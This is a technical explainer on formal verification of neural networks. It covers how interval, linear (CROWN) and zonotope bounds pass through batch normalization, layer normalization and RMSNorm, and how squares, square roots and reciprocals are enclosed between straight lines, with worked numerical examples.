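# Bounding normalization layers, reciprocals and square roots in neural network verification

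## What do normalization layers compute, and how does a verifier bound a network?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The set typically contains every slightly altered copy of one known input, such as a photograph in which each pixel may get a little lighter or darker. Nobody can test all the copies, and a search for harmful ones can miss them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A standard gradient-based attack, run for 200 steps with ten random restarts, found no altered image that the network misclassified. An exhaustive search then found one, within the same limit on pixel changes, that the network classified as a two.

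A verifier considers a whole set of inputs at once and computes, for each unit, a range guaranteed to contain the unit's value for every input in the set. Normalization layers, which shift and rescale the values inside a network to make it easier to train, are one place where these ranges can become too wide to be useful, depending mostly on what the layer divides by.

### The verification problem

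Suppose a classifier produces one score per class, and x₀ is an input that it classifies correctly. For each wrong class, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of that wrong class. The perturbation radius r fixes the input set: every x whose entries each lie within r of the matching entries of x₀. (Some work measures distance with other norms, which changes little here.) The task is to prove, for each wrong class, that

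margin(x) > 0 for every x within r of x₀.

Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-complete in general for networks with the ReLU activation function max(0, z), as *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out. Most verifiers therefore compute a provable lower bound on the smallest margin instead. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete, but if it is negative, the result is inconclusive because the network may have a real weak spot or the bound may be loose.

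Some verifiers are complete, meaning they always reach a yes or a no given enough time. They split the problem into pieces and bound each one, so looser bounds require more pieces. A binary search over radii gives the certified radius, the largest r for which the verifier proves the prediction unchanged.

### The three formulas

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the oldest of the three layers, which became standard in image networks. During training it looks at one feature at a time, across a mini-batch of m examples x₁, …, x_m that the network processes together:

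μ_B = (1/m) Σ_j x_j,  σ_B² = (1/m) Σ_j (x_j − μ_B)²

y_j = γ (x_j − μ_B) / √(σ_B² + ε) + β

Here j runs over examples. In a convolutional network, the averages also run over all image positions, separately for each channel. The scale γ and shift β are learned numbers that let the network undo the normalization, and the stabilizer ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero.

At inference this will not do, because the output for one image would depend on whichever other images happened to share its batch. The layer instead uses running statistics, a mean M and a variance V stored during training:

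y = γ (x − M) / √(V + ε) + β

Everything on the right-hand side except x is now a constant. Ioffe and Szegedy call the result "simply a linear transform", and it can be merged into the preceding layer.

Batch normalization suits recurrent networks badly. These process a sequence one step at a time, so they would need separate statistics for each step, and a test sequence may run longer than any sequence in the training data. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, turned the averaging around. Their layer takes its mean and variance over the n entries x₁, …, x_n that a single example produces in one layer:

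μ = (1/n) Σ_i x_i,  σ² = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − μ)²

y_i = γ_i (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β_i

The difference c_i = x_i − μ is the centred entry. Layer normalization does the same computation in training and at inference, so running statistics never replace μ and σ². It later became a standard part of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, where it normalizes the feature vector at each position of the text.

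Ba and colleagues gave the formula without ε, so the output is undefined when all n entries are equal, a case that a verifier may have to allow for. Later definitions add the constant. For example, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) suggests 10⁻⁶, while the code that Wu and He published in *Group Normalization* (2018) uses 10⁻⁵ by default.

RMSNorm drops the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that layer normalization owes its success to ignoring the overall scale of its inputs, and that subtracting the mean contributes little:

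y_i = γ_i x_i / √((1/n) Σ_j x_j² + ε) + β_i

The published formula for RMSNorm also omits ε. RMSNorm and layer normalization give the same output when the entries average zero. In the original experiments on translation, image classification and other tasks, RMSNorm performed about as well as layer normalization and cut running time by 7% to 64%. Many language models, including Meta's Llama series, now use RMSNorm, often without the shift β.

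Wu and He write batch, layer, instance and group normalization as one formula, with a different set of values to average over in each case. Group normalization averages over a group of channels and instance normalization over one channel. Both take their statistics from a single example, at inference as well as in training, so for a verifier they behave like layer normalization.

Batch normalization and layer normalization differ in whether the denominator depends on the input. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the derivatives for both. For batch normalization, leaving γ aside, the derivative of each output with respect to its own input is the constant 1/√(V + ε). For layer normalization, the matching factor is 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ² is computed from the input, which an attacker may alter. This factor multiplies a matrix that also depends on the input.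 Changing one entry of x changes all n outputs through the shared denominator. A verifier has to bound that denominator over the whole input set, and the smaller it can get, the larger the outputs the verifier must allow for.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper number for each unit through the network, layer by layer. For an affine map, meaning multiplication by a weight matrix W followed by the addition of a constant vector b, the centre and radius of the ranges are easier to work with than their endpoints. If the inputs have centre m and radius ρ, the outputs have

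centre Wm + b and radius |W|ρ,

where |W| is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. At the first layer m is x₀ and every entry of ρ is r. An increasing function such as ReLU simply applies to both endpoints. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

With x₀ = (1, 2) and r = 1, the input x₁ lies in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3]. Suppose the first layer computes y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂, using a matrix from an example that *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) borrows from the early verifier AI². The output centre is (0, 2). The radius of y₁ is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and that of y₂ is 1, so y₁ lies in [−3, 3] and y₂ in [1, 3].

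Each range is exact on its own. For example, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 give y₁ = 3. But y₁ = 3 only when x₂ = 1, and then y₂ = 1. So no input produces the point (3, 3), even though the box of ranges contains it.

Such impossible points can make a proof fail. Suppose the margin of this small network is 5.5 − ReLU(y₁) − y₂. Interval bounds only guarantee a margin of at least 5.5 − 3 − 3 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that it is positive. But the true margin is at least 1.5, because ReLU(y₁) + y₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = max(x₂, 2x₁), which never exceeds 4 on this set.

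*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows the same failure in a two-layer network, where a score difference must stay negative. The true maximum of that difference is −0.3, but the interval bound is 0.6. For any two consecutive linear layers, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ρ, while layer-by-layer intervals give |W₂||W₁|ρ. Taking absolute values before multiplying prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling.

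### Linear bounds and zonotopes

Linear bounds keep more information. Two affine functions bound each operation over its input range, one from below and one from above, and the verifier combines them into affine bounds on the margin in terms of the original input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, the best-known version. CROWN works backwards from the output. To get a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each activation with its lower line if the activation's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative.

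In the example, ReLU(y₁) enters the margin with a minus sign, so the upper line applies. Over [−3, 3], the line through the endpoints of the curve is 0.5y₁ + 1.5. Hence

margin ≥ 5.5 − (0.5y₁ + 1.5) − y₂ = 4 − 0.5y₁ − y₂ = 4 − x₁ − 0.5x₂.

The last step substitutes 2x₁ − x₂ for y₁ and x₂ for y₂. Part of the x₂ term then cancels, which does not happen with interval bounds. If every entry moves by at most r from x₀, the minimum of an affine function is its value at x₀ minus r times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which here is 2 − 1·(1 + 0.5) = 0.5. This lower bound on the margin is positive, so the proof succeeds, although the bound is 1 below the true minimum.

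The line depended on the range [−3, 3], which came from an earlier calculation. A wider range would have put the line higher above the ReLU curve and made the final bound looser. Loose bounds early in a network therefore loosen later ones, and normalization layers tend to occur many times in one network.

A zonotope describes the set of possible values as a centre plus shared noise terms, each ranging over [−1, 1]. If x₁ = 1 + e₁ and x₂ = 2 + e₂, the affine step gives exactly y₁ = 2e₁ − e₂ and y₂ = 2 + e₂, and the shared term e₂ captures the dependence between y₁ and y₂. The verifier then replaces ReLU(y₁) with 0.5y₁ + 0.75 + 0.75e₃, where the new noise term e₃ covers the approximation error. The lower bound on the margin is again 0.5.

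The gain over intervals can start at the first layer if the inputs are correlated, as they usually are in the middle of a network. The original form of the borrowed example has x₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃. The individual ranges are the same as before, but y₁ = 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃, which lies in [−2, 2], while intervals give [−3, 3].

### Soundness, tightness and the dependency problem

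All of these bounds hold for every input in the set, so they are sound. A range from minus a billion to a billion may be sound and still prove nothing, so a useful bound must also be tight, meaning close to the true extreme value. Designers of verifiers trade tightness for speed, but they can't give up soundness, because a bound that fails for even one input in the set is not a proof.

Much of the looseness comes from the dependency problem, which arises when a quantity appears twice in a formula and the verifier bounds the two occurrences as if they were independent. For example, if t lies in [0, 1], then t − t is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts the largest possible t from the smallest, and the smallest from the largest, and returns [−1, 1]. Linear bounds and zonotopes return exactly 0 because they add the coefficients 1 and −1 before computing a range.

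The same pattern appears in the first step of layer normalization, because x_i also appears in the mean. With the inputs above, x₁ lies in [0, 2] and μ in [0.5, 2.5], so bounding the two separately puts c₁ in [−2.5, 1.5]. But c₁ equals (x₁ − x₂)/2, which lies in [−1.5, 0.5], an interval half as wide. Writing the centring as multiplication by a single matrix before computing any bounds avoids this looseness.

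Division is harder to handle than subtraction because a quotient has no coefficients that simply add up to zero. For t in [1, 2], t/t is always 1, but bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives [0.5, 2]. Something similar happens in a normalization layer. Ba and colleagues show that multiplying all the inputs of layer normalization by the same factor leaves its output unchanged, although ε disturbs this slightly. If the input set lets that factor range from 1 to 2, a verifier that bounds c_i and the denominator separately computes an output range that varies fourfold, while the true output hardly changes.

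### Which operations are exact

For linear bounds, an affine map costs no tightness at all. If the margin is at least a·z + d, with a a row of coefficients, and z = Wx + b, then substitution gives

a·z + d = (aW)x + (a·b + d),

an equality, so the bound in terms of x is exactly as good as the one in terms of z. Zonotopes have the same property. Intervals behave the other way round, as the comparison in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* lays out. They are approximate on affine layers and exact on ReLU, while DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN, is exact on affine layers and approximate on ReLU. The price of the extra precision is time. For L layers of N units, the cost grows as L²N³ for DeepPoly and as LN² for intervals.

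Every other operation needs a relaxation, an enclosure slightly larger than the true set of outputs, unless it is linear over its input range, as ReLU is when its input never changes sign. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) lists activation functions, multiplication and division as the operations that a zonotope can only over-approximate. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found it "tricky" to bound a quotient directly with linear functions and split division into a reciprocal followed by a multiplication.

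Layer normalization splits into a short chain of operations. Computing the centred entries c_i is affine, but squaring them needs a relaxation. Averaging the squares and adding ε is affine. The square root, the reciprocal and the multiplication by c_i then each need their own relaxation, and the final scaling by γ and shift by β are affine. RMSNorm omits only the centring. Batch normalization at inference needs no relaxation.

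## Why does batch normalization add no difficulty once a network is trained?

Batch normalization is an affine map at inference, so linear bounds and zonotopes pass through it without loss of precision. Interval bounds lose precision on most affine maps, so showing that they lose none here requires a separate proof.

Many deployed networks no longer contain a batch normalization layer. Engineers multiply its constants into the weights of a neighbouring affine layer and then delete it, mainly for speed. This step is called folding. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) describes a training network with a separate normalization block and an inference network whose weights include it. *HaShiFlex* (2025), a design for an inference-only chip, relies on the same step.

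### Folding

Suppose an affine layer computes z = Wx + b and batch normalization follows. Let μ be the stored mean (M in the earlier formula) and let σ = √(V + ε), so that σ already contains the stabilizer. For one output unit,

y = γ(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)(Wx + b − μ) + β.

Multiplying out gives y = W'x + b', with

W' = (γ/σ)W and b' = (γ/σ)(b − μ) + β.

W' and b' do not depend on x, so a single calculation after training merges the two layers into one. Each output unit k has its own γ, β, μ and σ, and γ_k/σ_k multiplies row k of W. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) derives the same formulas with ε written out under the root. Dropping ε would matter for a unit whose output hardly varied during training. If V and ε are both 10⁻⁵, dropping ε makes the factor about 41% too large (a factor of √2).

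Take W = [2, −1], b = 0.5, μ = 1.5, σ = 2, γ = 3 and β = −1. Then γ/σ = 1.5, and

W' = [3, −1.5], b' = 1.5·(0.5 − 1.5) − 1 = −2.5.

If both inputs range over [0, 1], the folded layer's output, 3x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 2.5, lies in [−4, 0.5]. Without folding, z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 2.5], and the normalization maps these endpoints to 1.5·(−0.5 − 1.5) − 1 = −4 and 1.5·(2.5 − 1.5) − 1 = 0.5, which gives the same range.

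In a convolutional network, each channel k has one set of constants for all image positions. The folded kernel is W'_k = (γ_k/σ_k)W_k and the folded bias is b'_k = (γ_k/σ_k)(b_k − μ_k) + β_k. Both are the same at every position, so the folded layer is still a convolution.

The normalization may also come first, with the affine layer after it. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the formulas for this order. The factor γ_j/σ_j now multiplies column j of W, and the bias becomes

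b' = b + W(β − γμ/σ),

where the bracket is a vector with one entry per input. If both inputs in the example go through the same normalization before reaching W = [2, −1], each bracket entry is −1 − 2.25 = −3.25. The folded weights are again [3, −1.5], but the bias is −2.75 instead of −2.5.

Folding forwards takes more care when the output goes to several places. *Table-Based Neural Units* (2019) points out that if a batch normalization feeds a skip connection or a split, every convolutional layer directly connected to it needs the change. When folding backwards, changing W would give the wrong input to any other part of the network that uses z before normalization.

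### Why the interval bounds agree

The agreement in the example holds for any weights and any constants. Put the factors d_k = γ_k/σ_k on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros elsewhere. If the inputs have radius ρ, interval propagation through the two separate layers gives the radius |W|ρ after the first and |D||W|ρ after the second. The folded layer has weights DW, so its radius is |DW|ρ. Entry (k, j) of DW would normally be a sum over all the intermediate units, but only one term of the sum survives because D is diagonal:

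|(DW)_kj| = |d_k W_kj| = |d_k||W_kj|.

Because D is diagonal, each entry of DW is a single product, so |DW| = |D||W| and the radii are equal. The centres are also equal, since both calculations evaluate the same function at the same point. Merging two general weight matrices can tighten interval bounds by letting terms cancel, but here each sum has only one term. The same argument applies when D scales columns, since |WD| = |W||D|.

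Batch normalization only scales and shifts each axis separately (and flips it if γ is negative), so it maps a box of inputs to a box that contains no unreachable outputs.

Folding therefore saves an operation without changing the interval bounds. Linear bounds don't change either, because (aD)W = a(DW) for any row of coefficients a.

The layer can still widen ranges. A factor of 1.5 turned a range of width 3 into one of width 4.5, and a unit with a tiny stored variance may have a factor of 100. But the true range widens by the same factor, so any looseness from earlier layers stays the same size relative to the true range.

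Folding can tighten the bounds when it brings two full weight matrices next to each other. Suppose two units both equal x, with x in [0, 1]. The normalization multiplies them by 3 and 2, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is always x, but intervals give [0, 3] − [0, 2] = [−2, 3], whether or not the first layer has absorbed the factors. Multiplying all three matrices together gives [0, 1]. The whole gain comes from merging the two ordinary layers, which most networks prevent by having an activation function between them.

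### When folding fails

Batch normalization does add difficulty in training mode, because the layer then has no constants to fold. At the centre of the unit square, where z = 1, the unit above outputs 1.5·(1 − 1.5) − 1 = −1.75 with stored statistics. In training mode, with a batch of two and ignoring ε, its output depends on the other example. If that example has z = 0, the batch mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, the normalized value is +1, and the output is 3 − 1 = 2. If it has z = 2, the normalized value is −1 and the output is −4. The first output lies outside the range [−4, 0.5] computed from the stored statistics. A sound bound for training mode would have to cover the whole batch, with a denominator that depends on the inputs.

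Networks do sometimes keep batch normalization in training mode after training. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) reports that the released code of two well-known image generators, DCGAN and SAGAN, did this at test time, so their published results depend on how many images are generated at once. In *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (2025), a study of segmenting large biological images, a network gave different outputs in the two modes for the same images. Training mode gave better segmentations on some datasets but brought back visible seams between the tiles into which the images had been cut. The study's explanation is that a running average works only if the batch statistics are stable enough to represent the whole dataset.

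Switching a network to evaluation mode doesn't always supply the constants, either. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, the track_running_stats option controls whether the layer stores statistics, and a layer without them uses those of the current batch even in evaluation mode. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, has a training mode flag for the same purpose. According to ONNX's *BatchNormalization*, the flag is off by default and the layer then expects the estimated statistics as inputs, so a verifier that reads an ONNX file should check the flag before folding.

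Stored statistics can also change after someone has computed a bound. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* mentions a long-standing bug in certain versions of Keras, which kept updating the statistics even after the user had set the layer to testing mode. People also change them on purpose. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an attempt to reproduce a published model called LeWorldModel, scored one trained network in both modes, on training data and on held-out data. The scores differed between modes, and one term of the loss was 107.1 in evaluation mode but 3.0 in training mode. Resetting the statistics and averaging them over 100 to 200 training batches made the two modes agree again.

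A one-off repair like that is harmless if it is done before verification. It changes the constants, and hence W' and b', so bounds computed from the old values apply to a different network. If the system keeps re-estimating its statistics from test-time data, no fixed W' exists. The statistics also change during certified training, but *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) computes them from unperturbed data, so at each step they are constant with respect to the perturbation.

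A nonlinearity between the two layers is a milder obstacle. If the unit above applies ReLU to z before the normalization, z in [−0.5, 2.5] becomes [0, 2.5], and the normalized output lies in [−3.25, 0.5]. Folding the normalization constants into W and applying ReLU afterwards would wrongly give [0, 0.5]. But the normalization is still affine, so it can fold into the next affine layer or stay where it is without loosening the verifier's bounds.

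Layer, instance and group normalization, and RMSNorm, can't be folded in their usual form, because their denominators depend on the input.

### How verification tools handle the layer

*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) presents a program that translates networks and properties into the input formats of 13 verifiers. Before verification, it merges each batch normalization into a preceding convolution or matrix multiplication. Where there is none, it replaces the layer with an equivalent convolution that acts on one pixel at a time and has a separate weight and bias for each channel. This let verifiers without explicit support for batch normalization, which at the time included Neurify and Marabou, run on networks that contain it. Together with the program's other simplifications and translations, it raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers could handle from 30% to 74%.

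Others keep the layer and pass bounds through it. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018), a verifier based on linear bounds, gives batch normalization its own block, which scales and shifts the upper and lower bounds using the running averages. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) uses sets made of a centre image plus a weighted combination of other images, with linear constraints on the weights. Batch normalization multiplies every image by γ/σ, shifts the centre and leaves the constraints unchanged, so the exact output is another set of the same kind.

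The most explicit version is code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. TorchLean's *BatchNorm operator bounds (IBP + affine)* reduces the layer to y = scale·x + offset and describes both interval and affine propagation through it as exact for each component. It handles positive and negative scales separately, because a negative scale turns the lower input bound into the upper output bound and vice versa. If γ in the example were −3, z = −0.5 would give the upper end, 2, and z = 2.5 the lower end, −2.5. Code without this swap would return a lower bound above the upper one.

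Most of the trouble that tools have had with batch normalization seems to come from implementation details. An early version of auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library inside the verifier α,β-CROWN, crashed on a network with the layer while reading the network's structure, before computing any bounds. According to *BatchNorm2d support*, Lightrun's copy of the bug report, a developer announced a version with support on 3 July 2020. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists confusion between training and evaluation state among the ordinary bugs that can leave a certificate valid for a computation other than the intended one. Rounding adds a smaller mismatch, since the folded and unfolded layers are the same function only in exact arithmetic. *Memory-Driven Mixed Low Precision Quantization For Enabling Deep Network Inference On Microcontrollers* (2019) notes that folding can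 reduce accuracy when weights are stored in fewer than 8 bits.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists batch normalization in four of the 25 scored benchmarks in the field's annual competition. Two of the four use residual networks for image classification, with up to 3.8 million parameters, and five of the seven tools entered the one on CIFAR-100 images. A third uses traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are all +1 or −1. The two classifiers with batch normalization also have 2,368 and 832 real-valued parameters, while the one without it has none. Folding batch normalization into the ±1 weights would turn them into real numbers, so a tool that exploits ±1 weights has a reason to keep the layer separate.

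The fourth benchmark consists of two small transformers that classify images. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, cut the number of layers and attention heads because such networks are hard to verify. The team also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization.

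## How are squares, square roots and reciprocals bounded with straight lines?

The curved functions of one variable in layer normalization are the square, the square root and the reciprocal. Linear bounds and zonotopes both enclose each function between two straight lines over the range [l, u] that earlier bounds give for its input t.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the tightest convex enclosure of a function on a range is the convex hull of its graph, the smallest convex region that contains the curve. The square and the reciprocal (for positive t) are convex, so the hull is the region between the curve and its chord. CROWN allows one line on each side, so the chord can be the upper bound without any loss, and the lower bound has to be a tangent. The square root is concave, so its chord is the lower bound and a tangent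 is the upper bound.

With d for the point where the tangent touches, the lines are:

| Function | Chord | Tangent at d | Largest gap between curve and chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| t² | (l + u)t − lu, above | 2dt − d², below | (u − l)²/4 |
| √t | (t + √(lu))/(√l + √u), below | (t + d)/(2√d), above | (√u − √l)²/(4(√u + √l)) |
| 1/t, with l > 0 | (l + u − t)/(lu), above | (2d − t)/d², below | (1/√l − 1/√u)² |

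In an appendix on transformers, Shi and colleagues give rules for placing d. They take the midpoint (l + u)/2 for the square root and the reciprocal. They also prefer the midpoint for the square, but add a condition on the sign of the line.

### Keeping the square's lower line non-negative

The average of the squares goes into a square root, which has no real value for a negative input. Every square is at least 0, but a tangent to the parabola can dip below 0 at one end of the range, so a verifier that adds up many such tangents may compute a negative lower bound for the average. Shi and colleagues therefore require the lower line to be non-negative on the whole range.

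For l ≥ 0 the tangent is lowest at t = l, where it equals 2dl − d² = d(2l − d). With d positive, this is non-negative exactly when d ≤ 2l, so the rule should be

d = min((l + u)/2, 2l).

Shi and colleagues derive the condition d ≤ 2l for the tangent point d, but their printed formula has max where it should have min. On [1, 4], max gives d = 2.5 and the line 5t − 6.25, which is −1.25 at t = 1. With min, d = 2 and the line is 4t − 4, which is 0 at t = 1. On a narrow range such as [10, 11], the printed formula instead puts the tangent point at 20, outside the range. The resulting line, 40t − 400, rises only from 0 to 40, while the square rises from 100 to 121.

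Any tangent to the parabola lies below it, so the misprint alone can't make the square's lower bound unsound, but it can make the bound useless or put a negative number under the square root. The misprint may be a copying error, since the mirror case u ≤ 0 does need max, in the form d = max((l + u)/2, 2u).

If the range contains 0 in its interior, the only tangent that never goes negative is the horizontal one, so the rule is d = 0. The corrected rule is continuous with this case because 2l tends to 0 as l does, whereas the printed rule would make the tangent point jump from near u/2 to 0.

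The condition makes the lower bound loose at the upper end of the range. On [0.1, 4] it forces d = 0.2, and the line reaches only 1.56 at t = 4, where the square is 16. The midpoint tangent would reach about 12.2 there, but it would be about −3.8 at t = 0.1.

### How large the gaps become

The gap formulas take a line or two each. For the square, the chord minus the curve is

(l + u)t − lu − t² = (t − l)(u − t),

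which is largest at the midpoint, where both factors are (u − l)/2. For the square root, put s = √t. The curve minus the chord is then

(s − √l)(√u − s)/(√l + √u),

and this is largest when s is halfway between √l and √u. For the reciprocal, the chord minus the curve is (l + u − t)/(lu) − 1/t. Its derivative is −1/(lu) + 1/t², which is zero at t = √(lu), and the gap there is

1/l + 1/u − 2/√(lu) = (1/√l − 1/√u)².

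As l approaches 0, the first gap tends to u²/4 and the second to √u/4. The third grows like 1/l. For u = 4:

| l | Largest gap for t² | Largest gap for √t | Largest gap for 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 0.306 | 7.09 |
| 0.001 | 4.00 | 0.477 | 969 |

The chord is still the best possible upper line in the last row. Any sound upper line must be at least 1000 at t = 0.001, where the reciprocal equals 1000, and a straight line can't fall as fast as the curve does. At t = 2 the chord is about 500 and the true value is 0.5, so a single reachable input near zero makes the bound very loose even for inputs far from zero.

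If the computed range of the denominator includes zero, no straight line lies above the reciprocal. This can happen even when the true denominator is always positive. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes this failure for softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights by dividing exponentials by their sum. When the scores vary widely, the conservative range of the denominator crosses zero and certification fails. The paper rewrites softmax with logarithms to avoid the division.

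Shi and colleagues keep the division and prevent the lower bound on the denominator from reaching zero. The tangent to eᵗ at d is e^d(t − d + 1), which is positive at t = l only if d < l + 1, so they set d to the smaller of the midpoint and l + 1 − 0.01. In layer normalization, the lower lines for the squares are non-negative, so adding ε keeps the input to the reciprocal at √ε or more.

### The reciprocal in a zonotope

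A zonotope represents the error of an approximation by one new noise term with a fixed coefficient, so the upper and lower bounding lines must be parallel. *PaRoT* (2020) states the general task as finding the parallelogram of smallest area that contains the function's graph over the input range [l, u]. The parallelogram's vertical sides are at l and u, so minimizing its area means minimizing the vertical distance between the two lines.

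For a smooth convex function, the lower line is the tangent at a chosen point d, and the upper line is parallel to it and passes through one end of the curve. This is the left end if d lies to the right of the point where the tangent is parallel to the chord, and the right end if d lies to the left. Moving d away from that point in either direction makes the parallelogram between the lines taller, so the smallest one has the slope of the chord. Its height is the largest chord gap, so the table above also gives the heights for zonotopes.

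For the reciprocal, the chord has slope −1/(lu), and the parallel tangent touches at d = √(lu). With a new noise term e in [−1, 1], the relaxation is

1/t ≈ −t/(lu) + ½(1/√l + 1/√u)² + ½(1/√l − 1/√u)² e.

On [1, 4] this is −0.25t + 1.125 + 0.125e.

Its lower line, 2/√(lu) − t/(lu), reaches its minimum, 2/√(lu) − 1/l, at t = u. This minimum is negative whenever u > 4l. It is 0 on [1, 4], −6.8 on [0.1, 4] and −968 on [0.001, 4], while the true reciprocal never goes below 0.25 on any of these ranges. The line is still sound, but a verifier that multiplies a positive number by this reciprocal must allow for a negative product, and a later reciprocal may then have an input range that contains zero.

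Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, presented DeepT, a zonotope verifier that certified average radii 28 times larger than the best earlier method. boundlab, a Python library that reimplements DeepT's reciprocal, shows how the positivity constraint works. The tangent at d equals (2d − u)/d² at t = u, which is positive exactly when d > u/2, so the code takes

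d = max(√(lu), u/2 + 0.01).

According to the code's documentation, the constraint keeps the bounds from exploding when l is close to zero, as happens inside softmax when the sum of exponentials has a loose lower bound.

Once the constraint moves d to the right of √(lu), the upper line must pass through the left end of the curve, and the height becomes l(1/l − 1/d)². On [0.1, 4] this is 9.03 instead of 7.09, and on [0.001, 4] it is 999 instead of 969. Leaving aside the 0.01, the extra height never exceeds about 37%, which it reaches when u is a little under 12 times l. (A comment in the code describes choosing the endpoint with the lower intercept, but the code takes the larger intercept, as soundness requires.)

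The constraint also flattens both lines. Because they are parallel, they can't both be close to the curve at both ends. On [0.001, 4], the slope changes from −250 to about −0.25, so the upper line is still at 999 when t = 4. Without the constraint, the upper line meets the curve there, at 0.25, but the lower line is at −968.

CROWN's two lines need not be parallel, so it avoids the choice. The midpoint tangent to 1/t is

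4(l + u − t)/(l + u)².

The midpoint tangent and the chord (l + u − t)/(lu) are both positive multiples of l + u − t, which is at least l on [l, u]. The tangent is therefore positive on the whole range for any l > 0, without a special rule, although it can be very close to zero. On [0.001, 4], it falls to 0.00025 at t = 4. The area between the two lines on that range is about 1,998, compared with about 3,874 for the smallest parallelogram.

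### Bounding 1/√t in one step or two

The square root and the reciprocal always come one after the other in a normalization layer, so a verifier can also treat 1/√t as a single convex function. Its tangent at d is (3d − t)/(2d√d), and its chord joins (l, 1/√l) to (u, 1/√u). With q = √(lu)(√l + √u), the largest chord gap is

(l + √(lu) + u)/q − 3/(2(q/2)^(1/3)).

For u = 4, the gap is 0.127 at l = 1, 1.57 at l = 0.1 and 27.9 at l = 0.001. It still diverges as l approaches 0, but only like 1/√l.

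Bounding the square root and then the reciprocal gives the same upper line as bounding 1/√t directly. Because the reciprocal is decreasing, the upper bound combines an upper line for the reciprocal with a lower line for the root, and both lines are chords. The root's chord is exact at l and u, and the reciprocal's chord, drawn over [√l, √u], is exact at √l and √u. Their composition is therefore the straight line through the two endpoints of 1/√t.

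This works only if the verifier takes [√l, √u] as the range of the root. Since the root is increasing, evaluating it at the two endpoints gives this range exactly, with almost no computation. Taking the range from the root's linear bounds instead would make it too wide, because the tangent above the root overshoots at the ends. On [0.001, 4], the midpoint tangent reaches 2.12 at t = 4, where the root is 2. If the reciprocal's chord then ends at 2.12 instead of 2, the upper bound on 1/√t at t = 4 becomes 2.28, while the true value is 0.5.

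The lower lines differ because the two-step method combines a tangent to the reciprocal with a tangent above the root, and the midpoint rule makes these tangents touch their curves at points that don't correspond. The root's tangent touches at t = (l + u)/2, where the root is √((l + u)/2). The reciprocal's tangent touches where the root is (√l + √u)/2, which is smaller. The combined line therefore never touches the curve, and a tangent with the same slope always lies above it.

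On [1, 4] the two-step and one-step lines differ little. At t = 4 the two-step line is at 0.420 and the one-step midpoint tangent at 0.443, while at t = 1 the two-step line is higher, at 0.841 against 0.822. The difference grows with the ratio of u to l. On [0.001, 4], the two-step line is at −0.087 at t = 4 and the one-step line at 0.354. The two-step bound can be negative even though the tangents to the root and the reciprocal are each positive on their own ranges. At t = u the root's tangent is above √u, and the reciprocal's tangent can be negative at that larger input. With midpoint tangents this happens once u is more than about 280 times l. The one-step midpoint tangent equals (3l + u)/(4d√d) at t = u, with d = (l + u)/2, which is always positive.

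A verifier that keeps the plain interval [1/√u, 1/√l] alongside the lines can at least discard the negative values. It can also remove the mismatch altogether. If the root's tangent touches at d and the reciprocal's at √d, the composition is

2/√d − (t + d)/(2d√d) = (3d − t)/(2d√d),

which is exactly the one-step tangent at d.

### Choosing the tangent point by optimization

The midpoint is a convenient default tangent point but seldom the best one for a particular proof. On [0.1, 4], the tangent to 1/t at t = 4 equals only 0.49 at t = 0.1, where the reciprocal is 10, while the tangent at t = 0.1 falls to −380 at t = 4. The tangent that gives the best margin depends on the rest of the network, particularly on where in the range the worst case for the final bound lies.

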